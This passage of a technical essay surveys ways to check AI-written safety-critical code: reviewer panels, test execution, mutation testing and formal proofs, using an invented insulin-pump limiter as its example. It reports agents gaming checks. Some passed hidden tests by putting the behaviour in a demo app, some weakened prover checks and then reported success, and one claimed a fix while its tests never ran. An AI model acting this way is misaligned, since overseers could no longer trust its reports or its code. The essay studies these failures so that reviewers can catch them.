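A new conversation doesn't always lead to a much better review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code and compared ways for the same model to find them. A review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to distinguish from the new session's score. But a second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, so reviewing again was useful only in a new session. All of these scores are low, and most of the difficulty clearly came from something other than the choice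 of session.

Models might also prefer their own style of code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed models pairs of solutions without saying who had written them and asked which was better. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favored its own work, and that preference disappeared once they removed comments and type annotations and renamed variables. An auditor could have the reviewer judge the code in this stripped form, but the reviewer would also need to see the original, because comments often contain the safety claims that need checking.

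None of these measures can eliminate a shared blind spot. Jin and colleagues tested models in new conversations without information about authorship, and the models still accepted too many of their own errors.

### Panels of reviewers

If one reviewer might share the author's blind spot, a company could ask several. The benefit depends on how similar their errors are. With n reviewers and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel has roughly as much information as

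n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. If ρ is 0.4, nine reviewers are worth about 2.1 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, when judging how the meanings of pairs of sentences were related, were together worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. Adding more than five judges brought almost no benefit, and no way of weighting the votes recovered the missing information. The correlation between judges may be different for code, but a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the number of reviewers suggests.

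The rule for combining the reviewers' verdicts also matters. The table below uses the earlier invented example, in which reviewers miss 10% of defects on routine tasks and 90% on hard ones. It assumes that the panel members' verdicts are statistically independent for any given task.

| Arrangement | Miss rate with one defect planted in every task | Escapes, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
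| One reviewer | 18% | 4.95% |
| Three reviewers, and a majority must object | 12% | 4.99% |
| Three reviewers, and any objection blocks the change | 7% | 3.65% |
| One reviewer that misses only half of the defects on hard tasks | 14% | 2.95% |

Majority voting appears to improve the review considerably on planted defects, but it makes the review slightly worse on the author's actual defects. Most reviewers miss the defects on hard tasks, so the majority overrules the occasional reviewer that notices one. Blocking a change when any reviewer objects works better, but a single reviewer that is stronger on hard tasks outperforms the whole panel.

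The stricter rule also causes more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently rejects 10% of correct changes, at least one of them will object to about 27%. A safety team could reject fewer correct changes by investigating a lone objection before treating it as final. The change would stay blocked until someone had ruled out the suspected defect.

Panels may be more useful for that second step. Meta uses models from several developers to sort possible bugs that its automatically generated tests have flagged. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that in a trial on 600 such cases, more than 98% of those the models most confidently dismissed were false alarms. A safety team using a panel this way should still have a person inspect a sample of the dismissed warnings, because the models may all dismiss the same real defect.

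## Checking code by running it

If the author agent and the AI reviewer have misread a rule in the same way, reviewing the code again may not reveal the mistake. Running the code can, because the amount the pump delivers doesn't depend on how either model interpreted the rule. But someone still has to choose what to run and decide what the right result is, and they could get either wrong.

### From a suspicion to a reproduced failure

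A reviewer that can run code should try to turn each suspicion into a failing test:

1. State a specific failure. "The limiter handles time badly" is too vague to test. "After 10 mg at 10:59, the limiter allows another 10 mg at 11:01" is specific enough.
2. Write a test that should expose the failure, and take the expected result from the specification.
3. Run the test on the submitted version of the code.
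4. Keep the finding only if the test fails in the predicted way.

For the clock-hour error, the test could look like this, with a simulated motor that adds up what it delivers:

```
def test_limit_across_the_hour():
    continuous_infusion(10, now="10:59")
    continuous_infusion(10, now="11:01")
    assert motor.total_delivered() == 10
```

The agent's code delivers 20 mg, so the test fails. The same test will later show whether a fix works. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (Hora, 2026) examined 642 such tests from 15 Python systems and found that 95% reproduced a single bug. A reviewer with several findings will therefore usually need several tests.

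Some written reviews contain everything needed to write a test. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function meant to compute the greatest common divisor. Its review showed that the inputs 35 and 21 become 14 and 21 after one step and then stay at those values forever. An engineer can check this by calling the function once with 35 and 21.

A test can fail even when the code is correct, for example because of a missing file or a wrong expected value. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests from bug reports, accepts a failing test only after comparing its failure with the one in the report. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts the failures of generated tests by cause. The test may check something the specification doesn't require, the specification may be unclear or misleading, or the test may never have reached the program. On a safety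 project, an unclear specification is also worth reporting, because the agent that wrote the code may have had to guess what it meant.

### When the failure doesn't appear

A passing test shows only that one sequence of events did not cause the suspected failure in one environment. The suspicion may be wrong, but the test may also have used the wrong inputs, or the simulated motor may behave differently from the real one.

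How much a passing test should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to expose a real defect. Suppose a suspicion has a 50% chance of being right, and the test would expose the defect 80% of the time and never fail on correct code. If the test passes, the chance that the defect is real falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

In the earlier invented example, the ordinary project should report findings that are at least 18% likely to be right, so it could drop this finding. The safety-critical project had a threshold of 0.1%, so it should keep investigating it.

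Failures that depend on timing are especially easy to miss. If two simultaneous requests cause an overdose in 1% of runs, 100 runs will all pass about 37% of the time.

Sometimes the tests don't run at all. In one case Gao describes, an agent fixing a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, deleted a neighboring function's return value. Pytest then crashed on startup, before running any of the four selected tests. When Gao restored the return value, the tests ran and the original bug was still there. In a similar case in Django, the agent claimed a fix although neither of the two requested test suites had reached its tests. Gao counts such results as unknown, and a review gate should do the same.

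### The main methods

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) explains that an executable test combines a setup, an input and an oracle. The main methods differ mostly in where the input and oracle come from.

| Method | Input | Oracle | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test | Chosen actions at a real entry point, such as a button press | The result the specification requires | Pass or fail for each scenario | Scenarios nobody chose |
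| Property-based test | Many generated sequences of actions | A property that must always hold | A sequence that breaks the property | Missing properties, and sequences the generator never produces |
| Fuzzing | Large amounts of random or altered data | Usually a crash or a hang | The data that caused it | Wrong results that don't cause a crash |
| Comparison with an independent implementation | The same actions for both programs | The other program's output | Actions on which the two disagree | Mistakes that both programs share |
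| Fault injection | Normal actions plus a deliberate fault, such as a power cut | A property that must hold despite the fault | Faults that the system handles badly | Faults nobody thought of |
| Mutation testing | Deliberately altered copies of the code | The existing tests | Alterations that the tests missed | Requirements missing from both code and tests |

End-to-end tests are the most direct way to find safety code that isn't connected. The pump agent's tests called the limiter but missed the bypass. A test that presses the simulated button and measures what the motor delivers would reveal it. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds programming tasks for training agents, also tests code through its public entry points. For programs that store information between calls, it tests whole sequences of calls.

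A property-based test of the pump would generate requests in both modes at random times and check after each delivery that the pump had delivered at most 10 mg in the last 60 minutes. It could find both the bypass and the clock-hour error even if no one suspected them. But if the generator kept every sequence within one clock hour, the test would miss the clock-hour error, as the agent's tests did.

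Fuzzing alone would probably find neither, because an overdose doesn't crash the program. For the same reason, fuzzing the rebuilt Linux utilities could not reveal options that did nothing. Engineers can partly solve this by adding an assertion that stops the simulated pump whenever the total exceeds 10 mg.

The second program used for comparison can be slow and simple. It could store every delivery and add up those from the last 60 minutes each time. Its author should work from the specification without seeing the limiter, although both authors may still misread it in the same way.

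Fault injection matters most once the basic logic works. An engineer might cut the power after the motor runs but before the pump records the delivery, then check whether the pump allows too much after it restarts. The review system needs fault injection too. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) injected faults into a tool that asks another company's model to review an agent's work. If someone cancelled a review while its process was shutting down, the tool could still count the review as complete.

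### Mutation testing and the mutation score

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes small changes to the code, producing copies called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A mutant is detected if at least one test fails. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that they always behave like the original, so no test could detect them. The mutation score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants detected / non-equivalent mutants.

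Here are six mutants of the pump agent's change. The test requests 6 mg at 10:10 and again at 10:40, and passes only if the limiter grants 6 mg and then 4 mg.

| Change to the code | Result | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit from 10 to 11 | Grants 6 and 5 | Yes |
| Never add the granted amount to the total | Grants 6 and 6 | Yes |
| Replace "min" with "max" | Grants 10 first | Yes |
| Never reset the total | Grants 6 and 4 | No |
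| Send the infusion straight to the motor | The limiter still grants 6 and 4 | No |
| Swap the two numbers being added | Always behaves like the original | Equivalent |

The tests detect three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. One undetected mutant shows that no test crosses an hour boundary, and the other shows that no test uses the pump's infusion function.

The pump could still be unsafe with a perfect score. Suppose the agent adds two tests. The first requests 10 mg at 10:59 and another 10 mg at 11:01, and passes only if the limiter grants both. The second requests a 12 mg infusion and passes only if the motor delivers 10 mg. The score rises to 100%, but the first test requires the limiter to allow an overdose, and the button still bypasses the limiter.

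A cruder check replaces the whole program with a dummy. *ProgramGym* (2026) does this to find tests that don't depend on what the program does, such as one that checks only that the program finishes. These checks are more informative than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that coverage can include lines that ran before a test failed.

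### Exposing the pump's defects

| Defect | Test that exposes it | Correct result | Result with the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button bypasses the limiter | Infuse 10 mg at 10:10, then request 10 mg with the button at 10:20 | 10 mg in total | 20 mg |
| The limiter counts by clock hour | Infuse 10 mg at 10:59, then request another 10 mg at 11:01 | 10 mg in total | 20 mg |
| The description "guarantees" the limit | Either test above | The limit holds | The claim is false |

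Each test needs a newly started pump so that earlier deliveries don't affect the result. Even if the agent fixed the code and both tests passed, that wouldn't prove the guarantee.

### The oracle problem

Generating test inputs is easier than knowing the right output for each one. This difficulty, known as the oracle problem, is most serious when one agent writes both the code and the tests. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) points out that tests a model writes for its own code can inherit the model's blind spots or contain wrong expected outputs, like the test that requires an overdose at 11:01.

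Tests also need to accept correct programs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses two measures:

- fidelity = correct programs that pass / all correct programs
- kill rate = faulty programs that fail / all faulty programs

A test with an absurd expected output fails every program, including correct ones. It has a perfect kill rate but a fidelity of zero, so a high kill rate alone is weak evidence that a test is good.

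Models often get these tests wrong. *REAgent* (2026), a system for fixing software issues, counted a bug-reproduction test as correct only if it reproduced the bug and then passed once the official fix was applied. Tests meant to protect existing behavior had to pass both before and after the fix. Only 12.97% of tests met these criteria when a model wrote them directly. With REAgent's more elaborate method, the average ranged from 23.44% to 46.41%. An AI reviewer's failing test therefore needs checking against the specification before it blocks a change.

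One remedy is to separate the people or agents who write the tests from those who write the code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives them separate workspaces and has both work from the same specification. Each new group of tests must fail on the previous version of the program and pass on the finished one. For some tasks, the tests also run against valid alternative programs and deliberately faulty ones.

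Two agents in separate workspaces can still misread the specification in the same way, especially if they are the same model. For the pump, a clinician or safety engineer could supply a few worked examples, such as the doses at 10:59 and 11:01, so that the code is tested against expected results that neither agent wrote.

### How many wrong patches pass ordinary tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong patches pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed those tests, and the paper's stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

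In this method, a model first writes tests from the issue and the official fix. Another step loosens any test tied too closely to that fix. A program then finds relevant lines that the tests don't run, so the model can write tests for them.

The second stage resembles mutation testing. A model writes variations of the official fix that are meant to be plausible but wrong, and that pass the benchmark's original tests. Three models then vote on whether each variation is equivalent to the fix. If a wrong variation also passes the new tests, a model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent one fails, a model loosens the test responsible.

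Running a line of code is often not enough to reveal what is wrong with it. The initial tests caught at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to only 198, but adding the wrong variations raised it to 251.

In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so twenty-five patches passed the test without converting the password to text. Those patches would have failed if the password were a number.

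That example also illustrates the main objection to SWE-ABS, that the stronger tests may require more than the issue does. Yu and colleagues summarize the issue as asking for a different way of passing the password, with no mention of numeric passwords. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with tests that enforced details of the official fix, and corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks instead would lower rejections to 1,683, or about 15% of the patches.

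Some overly strict tests probably remain. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 Django patches that SWE-ABS had rejected, they reclassified eight as correct. In seven cases the test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the wording of a message, and in the eighth the test was broken. They also reclassified three of 30 accepted patches as wrong after finding inputs that the official fix handled but the patches didn't. That left 55 patches counted as wrong, and as noted earlier, the labels of 32 of them are in doubt.

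The 19.78% figure is therefore uncertain, and probably too high if the issue text is the only standard for correctness. It is still strong evidence that passing a project's usual tests isn't enough for safety-critical code. A safety project can avoid much of the dispute by basing its tests on a full specification. If a test fails and the specification doesn't cover the case, the responsible engineer should decide what the code must do.

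### What agents' own tests establish

Author agents often test their work, but how much they test is a poor predictor of how many tasks they solve. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%.

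Many of these files contained few real checks. On solved tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests, it averaged five assertions and about 20 statements that printed a value. A printed value helps only if the agent reads it and recognizes that it is wrong.

The researchers then asked two models to write more test files and two to write none:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
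|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but this doesn't mean that testing is useless. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests, and the results are compatible with a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. The benchmark also used its own weak tests to judge what counted as solved, which could have hidden some improvements.

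Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, looked at what each check could prove. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks, then replayed each one on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. Of the checks that passed on the agent's version, 2,548 gave a clear comparison:

| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | What the check shows | Checks |
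|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | It can detect the bug | 1,007 (39.5%) |
| Fails | Fails | It detects a difference but would reject the developers' fix | 370 (14.5%) |
| Passes | Passes | It can't detect the bug | 1,141 (44.8%) |
| Passes | Fails | It contradicts the developers' fix | 30 (1.2%) |

The checks in the last two rows, 46.0% of the total, would all have passed even if the agent had never fixed the bug. In 23.8% of runs without any feedback, the agent submitted a patch supported only by such checks.

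Telling the agent whether each check also passed on the buggy code lowered that share to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% for a general reminder to think about what the check covered. This advantage over the reminder was smaller than the ten points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful effect, and it didn't appear with a second model. The feedback also didn't noticeably increase the share of bugs the agent fixed.

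A gate could use the same replay, which added a median of only 11 seconds per run. For a bug fix, it would require at least one new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. New features need more care, because the pump agent's tests would fail on the old code just because the limiter didn't exist yet. A test that requests a 12 mg infusion and measures the motor would be fairer, since it can run on both versions. Xu and Wu also point out that a test can fail on the old code and pass on the new code but still cover only one form of the bug.

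Access to a good test suite can create a different problem, because an agent can pass the tests without building what was requested. In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222. The tests these agents wrote didn't cover interactions such as clicking and dragging. Agents with access usually passed nearly all of the tests, but often by putting the library's behavior in the demonstration app, and one delivered no library. An organization could keep some tests hidden from the author agent, but hidden tests of the same app would have missed this too, so it also needs to test the requested component itself.

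Feedback from running tests can also reward agents for writing tests that pass rather than tests that check the right things. *Executable but Unfaithful* took 165 sets of tests and removed the mocks, which stand in for other components, and the checks on how the code used those mocks. It then asked models to restore both. In the Python tests, DeepSeek restored 72% of the checks when working without an agent's tools. Three agents running on the same model restored 37% to 47%, and the one whose tests passed most often, at 96%, restored the fewest.

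These checks can catch defects that don't show in the final result. In the study's example, a payment function contacts the bank a third time after the second attempt has succeeded. It returns the right answer, so only a check on the number of calls reveals the error. A pump that ran its motor twice but reported one dose would need the same kind of check.

### Combining reading and running

Running code and reading it have different weaknesses. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running code can require a separate setup for each task and may fail to distinguish good patches from bad ones. Reading takes fewer resources, but surface features such as style can influence the verdict. *SWE-RM* (2025) adds that test suites can be noisy, and that a model's score can give an agent more detailed feedback than a pass or fail result. Shen and colleagues cite earlier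 work that found the two approaches work best together.

There is less direct evidence about how much running code improves a review. OpenAI's reviewer improved when it gained both the ability to run code and access to the repository, so the effect of execution alone is unclear. *FactReview* (2026) isolated the effect of execution in a related task, checking the claims in scientific papers. On 28 papers with code, the system's rate of wrongly supporting claims rose from 6.5% to 8.0% when execution was removed. The effect is modest, and many claims in a paper can't be checked by running its code.

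The information a reviewer gets from the run also matters. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* describes two earlier experiments with different results. In one, by Guo and colleagues, five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches when they received official test results instead of unverified notes. In the other, Zhan and colleagues told two models only that all tests had passed, and this had no significant effect on their judgments. Most reviewers will have much weaker evidence than official test results.

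The software that reports the results can also be wrong. In the same replication, reviewers received the results of running each requirement's examples, but a check found discrepancies for 389 of 1,036 programs. Some results left out examples or assessed them incorrectly, so the researcher had to correct the software and repeat the affected reviews.

Running a reviewer's proposed fix can expose false alarms. The replication tested a filter that can overturn a rejection if the fix fails the tests or behaves the same as the original program. Using hidden tests, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections. For safety-critical code, a failed fix shouldn't be enough to dismiss a finding, because a reviewer can identify a real defect and still repair it badly.

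A reviewer that can run code may still not run the right test. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could write and run their own tests, yet accepted many of the patches labeled wrong. A gate could require the reviewer to list its serious suspicions and attach the test, the code version and the output for each one, so that an engineer could see which suspicions it had tested.

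## Checking code by machine-verified proof

Unlike passing tests, a proof can cover every possible sequence of events. A program can check the proof without relying on the judgment of the author agent or the AI reviewer. But the proof shows only that the code someone included in it follows the rules someone wrote down.

### Contracts and proof obligations

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a specification. In a common form, each function has a contract, with a precondition that must hold when the function starts and a postcondition that must hold when it finishes. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, marks these with the keywords "requires" and "ensures".

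Below is a possible contract for the corrected limiter, which keeps a record of deliveries. "Total" means the milligrams that the record shows for the last 60 minutes.

```
limiter.allow(mg, now) returns granted
  requires  mg >= 0
  requires  now is no earlier than any entry in the record
  requires  total <= 10
  ensures   granted = min(mg, 10 - total before the call)
  ensures   the record gains the entry (granted, now)
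  ensures   the record loses only entries at least 60 minutes old
  ensures   total <= 10
```

A tool compares the code with the contract and derives proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to meet the contract. One obligation for the limiter is:

if mg ≥ 0 and total ≤ 10, then total + min(mg, 10 − total) ≤ 10.

This obligation is the delivery step of the earlier induction argument. A prover then tries to discharge each obligation, or show that it is true for all possible values. Nobody has to choose test inputs, and a proof covers a request for 10,000 mg as well as one for 6 mg.

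When a proof fails, the prover can often give a counterexample. The agent's original limiter would violate this contract on the doses at 10:59 and 11:01. That limiter keeps no record, but the contract can still refer to one because verification tools allow ghost data, which exists only for the proof and not in the running program.

### A proved limiter that the button bypasses

All of these obligations are about `limiter.allow`. The function for the patient's button never calls the limiter, so the prover can discharge them all while the pump still delivers 20 mg in an hour.

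To catch the bypass, an engineer can add a contract to the motor:

```
motor.deliver(mg)
  requires  the limiter has granted exactly mg for this delivery
  ensures   that grant is used up
```

Whenever one function calls another, the tool has to show that the caller meets the precondition. The continuous infusion meets it because it passes on the amount the limiter has just granted. The button's function doesn't, so the proof fails at the line that runs the motor.

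With this contract, a missing integration makes the proof fail, but only if the tool analyzes the button's function. If someone has excluded the file containing that function from the proof, the tool won't report the bypass. The proof also covers only the software, so it can't show that the physical motor delivers the amount requested.

### Contracts that allow too much

Without the line that fixes the granted amount, the contract would accept a limiter that always grants zero.

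*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if it allows more than one result for the same input. The paper's tool shows that a specification is weak by altering the code until it finds a version that still passes the proof but gives a different answer. In one example, a program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. A version that always returns zero also passes, although the original returns 462 for one input.

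Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. The benchmarks had labeled hundreds of these as strong. A weak specification can be deliberate, like the pump's safety property, which allows any dose up to the limit. But the label "verified" alone is poor evidence that a program does what its users want.

Larger systems have had the same problem. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. In that study, researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the proof still passed. If a pump's specification had a similar gap, its code could pass the proof and still deliver the same dose twice.

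### Security software written by agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes how AI agents at the German company secunet wrote a large collection of security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language restricted so that tools can analyze it. The collection includes encryption routines and the protocols TLS, SSH and IKEv2, which protect web connections, remote logins and private networks.

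The agent wrote the code, contracts and tests, ran the prover GNATprove, and made corrections based on its error messages. A human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proof steps. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations, although 5,039 of them belong to a component that a person wrote. The total is a poor measure of how much the proofs cover, because an obligation can be as small as showing that one number stays within its range.

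| Software | What GNATprove established | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | The code computes the specified function | 34,820, including the next row |
| Post-quantum encryption and signatures | No run-time errors | Counted above |
| IKEv2, SSH, and TLS with a messaging client | No run-time errors | 6,725 |
| Certificate authority | No run-time errors, and correct parsing of certificates and requests | 2,696 |
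| Hash map, written by a person | The code behaves as specified | 5,039 |

A run-time error is a failure such as reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. Ruling these out for every input is valuable because attackers often exploit them. But code without run-time errors can still violate the protocol standard it is meant to follow, or make a pump deliver twice the permitted dose.

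SSH derives each session key by hashing several fields in a fixed order, and the agent's SSH code swapped two of them. GNATprove still discharged every proof obligation, and the opening handshake worked because it doesn't depend on the derived keys. The connection failed only when the software exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's code would probably have missed the defect, because both would have swapped the same fields.

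Another defect was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. It passed every proof and the official test values for that size, and only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

GNATprove made no error in either case, because nobody had given it the violated rule to prove. A proof about a program's results also doesn't cover how long the program takes, which matters in cryptography because timing can reveal secrets. Philipp checked timing with separate tools. A pump's alarm would also need a timing check, since an alarm that sounds too late may not help the patient.

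The agents sometimes weakened a check instead of fixing the code, then reported success, so someone also has to review what the prover was set to accept or skip.

Based on one comparison, Philipp estimates that this approach needed 20 to 40 times less human time than verifying comparable code by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks (240 hours) for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation with a proof that it has no run-time errors, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. That gives a factor of 40, which Philipp halves to allow for review and for writing the agent's instructions. Even a much smaller saving would make verification practical for more safety-critical code, but the comparison doesn't cover proofs that code follows its standard, which usually take more work.

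### Verifying ordinary Java

Few companies write their products in SPARK or Dafny. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that lets the agent write Java instead. The Java must follow strict structural rules so that software can extract a model of how the controller switches between operating modes. FORGE then translates the code and this model into the input languages of three verification tools. If a check fails, FORGE traces the failure back to the Java and gives the agent a correction to make.

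The researchers tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.8 on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a chemical-detecting robot. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. None of the 30 single attempts without feedback passed every check, but 11 of them didn't compile. A better comparison is another 15 runs in which the agent received feedback on compiling and translation but not from the verifiers. The final code from all 15 failed at least one verifier.

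Some of the failures had little to do with safety. Every first draft for the ground robot had a name that clashed with a reserved word. In the chemical detector, one tool flagged a final mode with no exit, which was harmless in the Java code. The agent was therefore partly learning to satisfy the tools rather than fixing dangerous code.

FORGE also generates its Dafny contracts from the Java, so a wrong limit in the code could be carried into the contract. Its early templates produced some obligations that were trivially true, and the researchers had to strengthen them and add a check for empty proofs. Nobody has proved that the extracted models behave like the Java they came from. Wei and colleagues describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review, not as certification.

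### Larger programs

Agents can now verify some whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-file projects with specifications already written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent fully completed 27 projects but couldn't prove any of the specifications in the hardest ones. It tended to attempt each proof separately instead of building shared results that many proofs could use. These tests were published in August 2026, so current models may do better.

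In another project, ten agents wrote and verified a version of the compression library zlib. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't rule out a compressor that leaves the data unchanged.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this library. A Claude agent, which didn't know that the code was verified, ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on. The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but Lean's design prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs, so it is only partly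 evidence for the proofs.

### The dispute over verified cryptographic libraries

A public dispute in 2026 over libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, centered on what "formally verified" means. Neither side described the code as agent-written, but the same problems could arise in code that agents write.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the libraries. Nine were in code that had no proof, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging system Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

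In February, when Kobeissi had published only some of these findings, Cryspen's Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan acknowledged several recent bugs but wrote that none had been found in the verified code and that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. A security advisory published the same day, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), listed fixes for several issues and credited Kobeissi with reporting some of them first.

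Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL\*, an older verified library written by researchers and PhD students. The developers twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small amount of unverified code around it.

Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, then answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs and identifies two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a post-quantum encryption standard, and one false statement in a proof.

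One of the specification errors concerns rounding. A program can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half of the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. The specification correctly adds 1,664 when dividing by 3,329, but it wrongly adds the same number when dividing by a power of two. As a result, decompressing zero can give 832 instead of zero. The false statement in the proof was that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

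The running code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. A proof comparing the two should therefore have failed, but the build settings made the tool accept that proof without checking it. According to Symbolic Software, the project's documentation still listed the module as verified.

The two accounts conflict on whether the proofs ran. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be re-verified before any change is merged. Symbolic Software found that the build skipped modules marked as slow and that no automated run turned them back on. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells security audits and Cryspen develops verified software, but the build files and logs can settle a question like this.

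Bhargavan's statement about verified code is defensible if it means only the code that runs, but much harder to defend as a description of the whole verification effort, because users of a verified library also rely on its specifications and on someone having checked the proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects documented and managed them very differently.

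### What an AI reviewer can add

An AI reviewer has little reason to recheck a proof that a prover has accepted. It can be more useful for checking what the prover assumes, starting with whether the specification matches its source. *SWE-Proof* (2026) points out that software can't fully check this because the source is written in ordinary language, and that the agent that wrote a specification is a poor judge of it. Its audit rejected between a third and a half of the specifications written by agents, and close to two thirds when the agent did the whole task.

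*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has one model translate the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. For the pump, the translation "at most 10 mg in each clock hour" would clearly differ from the requirement "at most 10 mg in any 60 minutes". Letting the second model also see the formal specification lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, perhaps because the model then read the intended meaning into the specification.

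The reviewer should also check whether each precondition will hold in practice. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes proved a program correct only for inputs on which its main loop never runs. Similarly, the pump agent could add a precondition that every delivery in the record comes from the current clock hour. Its original limiter would then pass verification, because the contract would exclude the case at 11:01.

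Zhai and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could catch such problems in 12 pairs of sound and defective packages, all of which had passed their proofs. The auditor identified all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. The researchers chose the pairs and planted the defects. With only 12 defects, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%.

A direct way to test a specification is to run the proof on code known to be wrong. Wang and colleagues explain that an incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. A safety team could keep the clock-hour limiter as a test case and reject any contract it satisfies.

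The proof's assumptions need checking too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a false proof appear valid, because compiled code and Lean's logic gave different answers to the same question. Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. A reviewer should obtain such a list for every important proof and look for anything the prover accepted without checking. It should also examine any translation between the program and the prover's language, which can lose properties that matter for security (Kobeissi, *Verification Facade*, 2026).

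Finally, the reviewer should establish which code the proof covers. For the pump, it could compare the functions that the prover analyzed with everything that can run the motor. If the button's function is missing from the proof, the claim that the pump is "formally verified" fails a claim audit. An accurate claim would be that the prover checked `limiter.allow` in the submitted version but not `on_demand_dose`.

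## Combining reviewers, tests, proofs and people

A safety project needs several checks with different gaps, because a proof of the limiter doesn't cover the button and a test of the button doesn't cover every sequence of doses. The project also has to put the checks in a sensible order and find out how many defects get past all of them.

### A gate in seven layers

A change to safety-critical code would have to pass every layer of this gate:

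1. A responsible person approves the specification, including worked examples, before the author agent starts. The gate rejects any change in which the agent also edits the specification.
2. Software builds the version that would ship, traces every path to the dangerous action, and runs conventional code analyzers.
3. The project runs tests that the author agent didn't write, through the product's real entry points.
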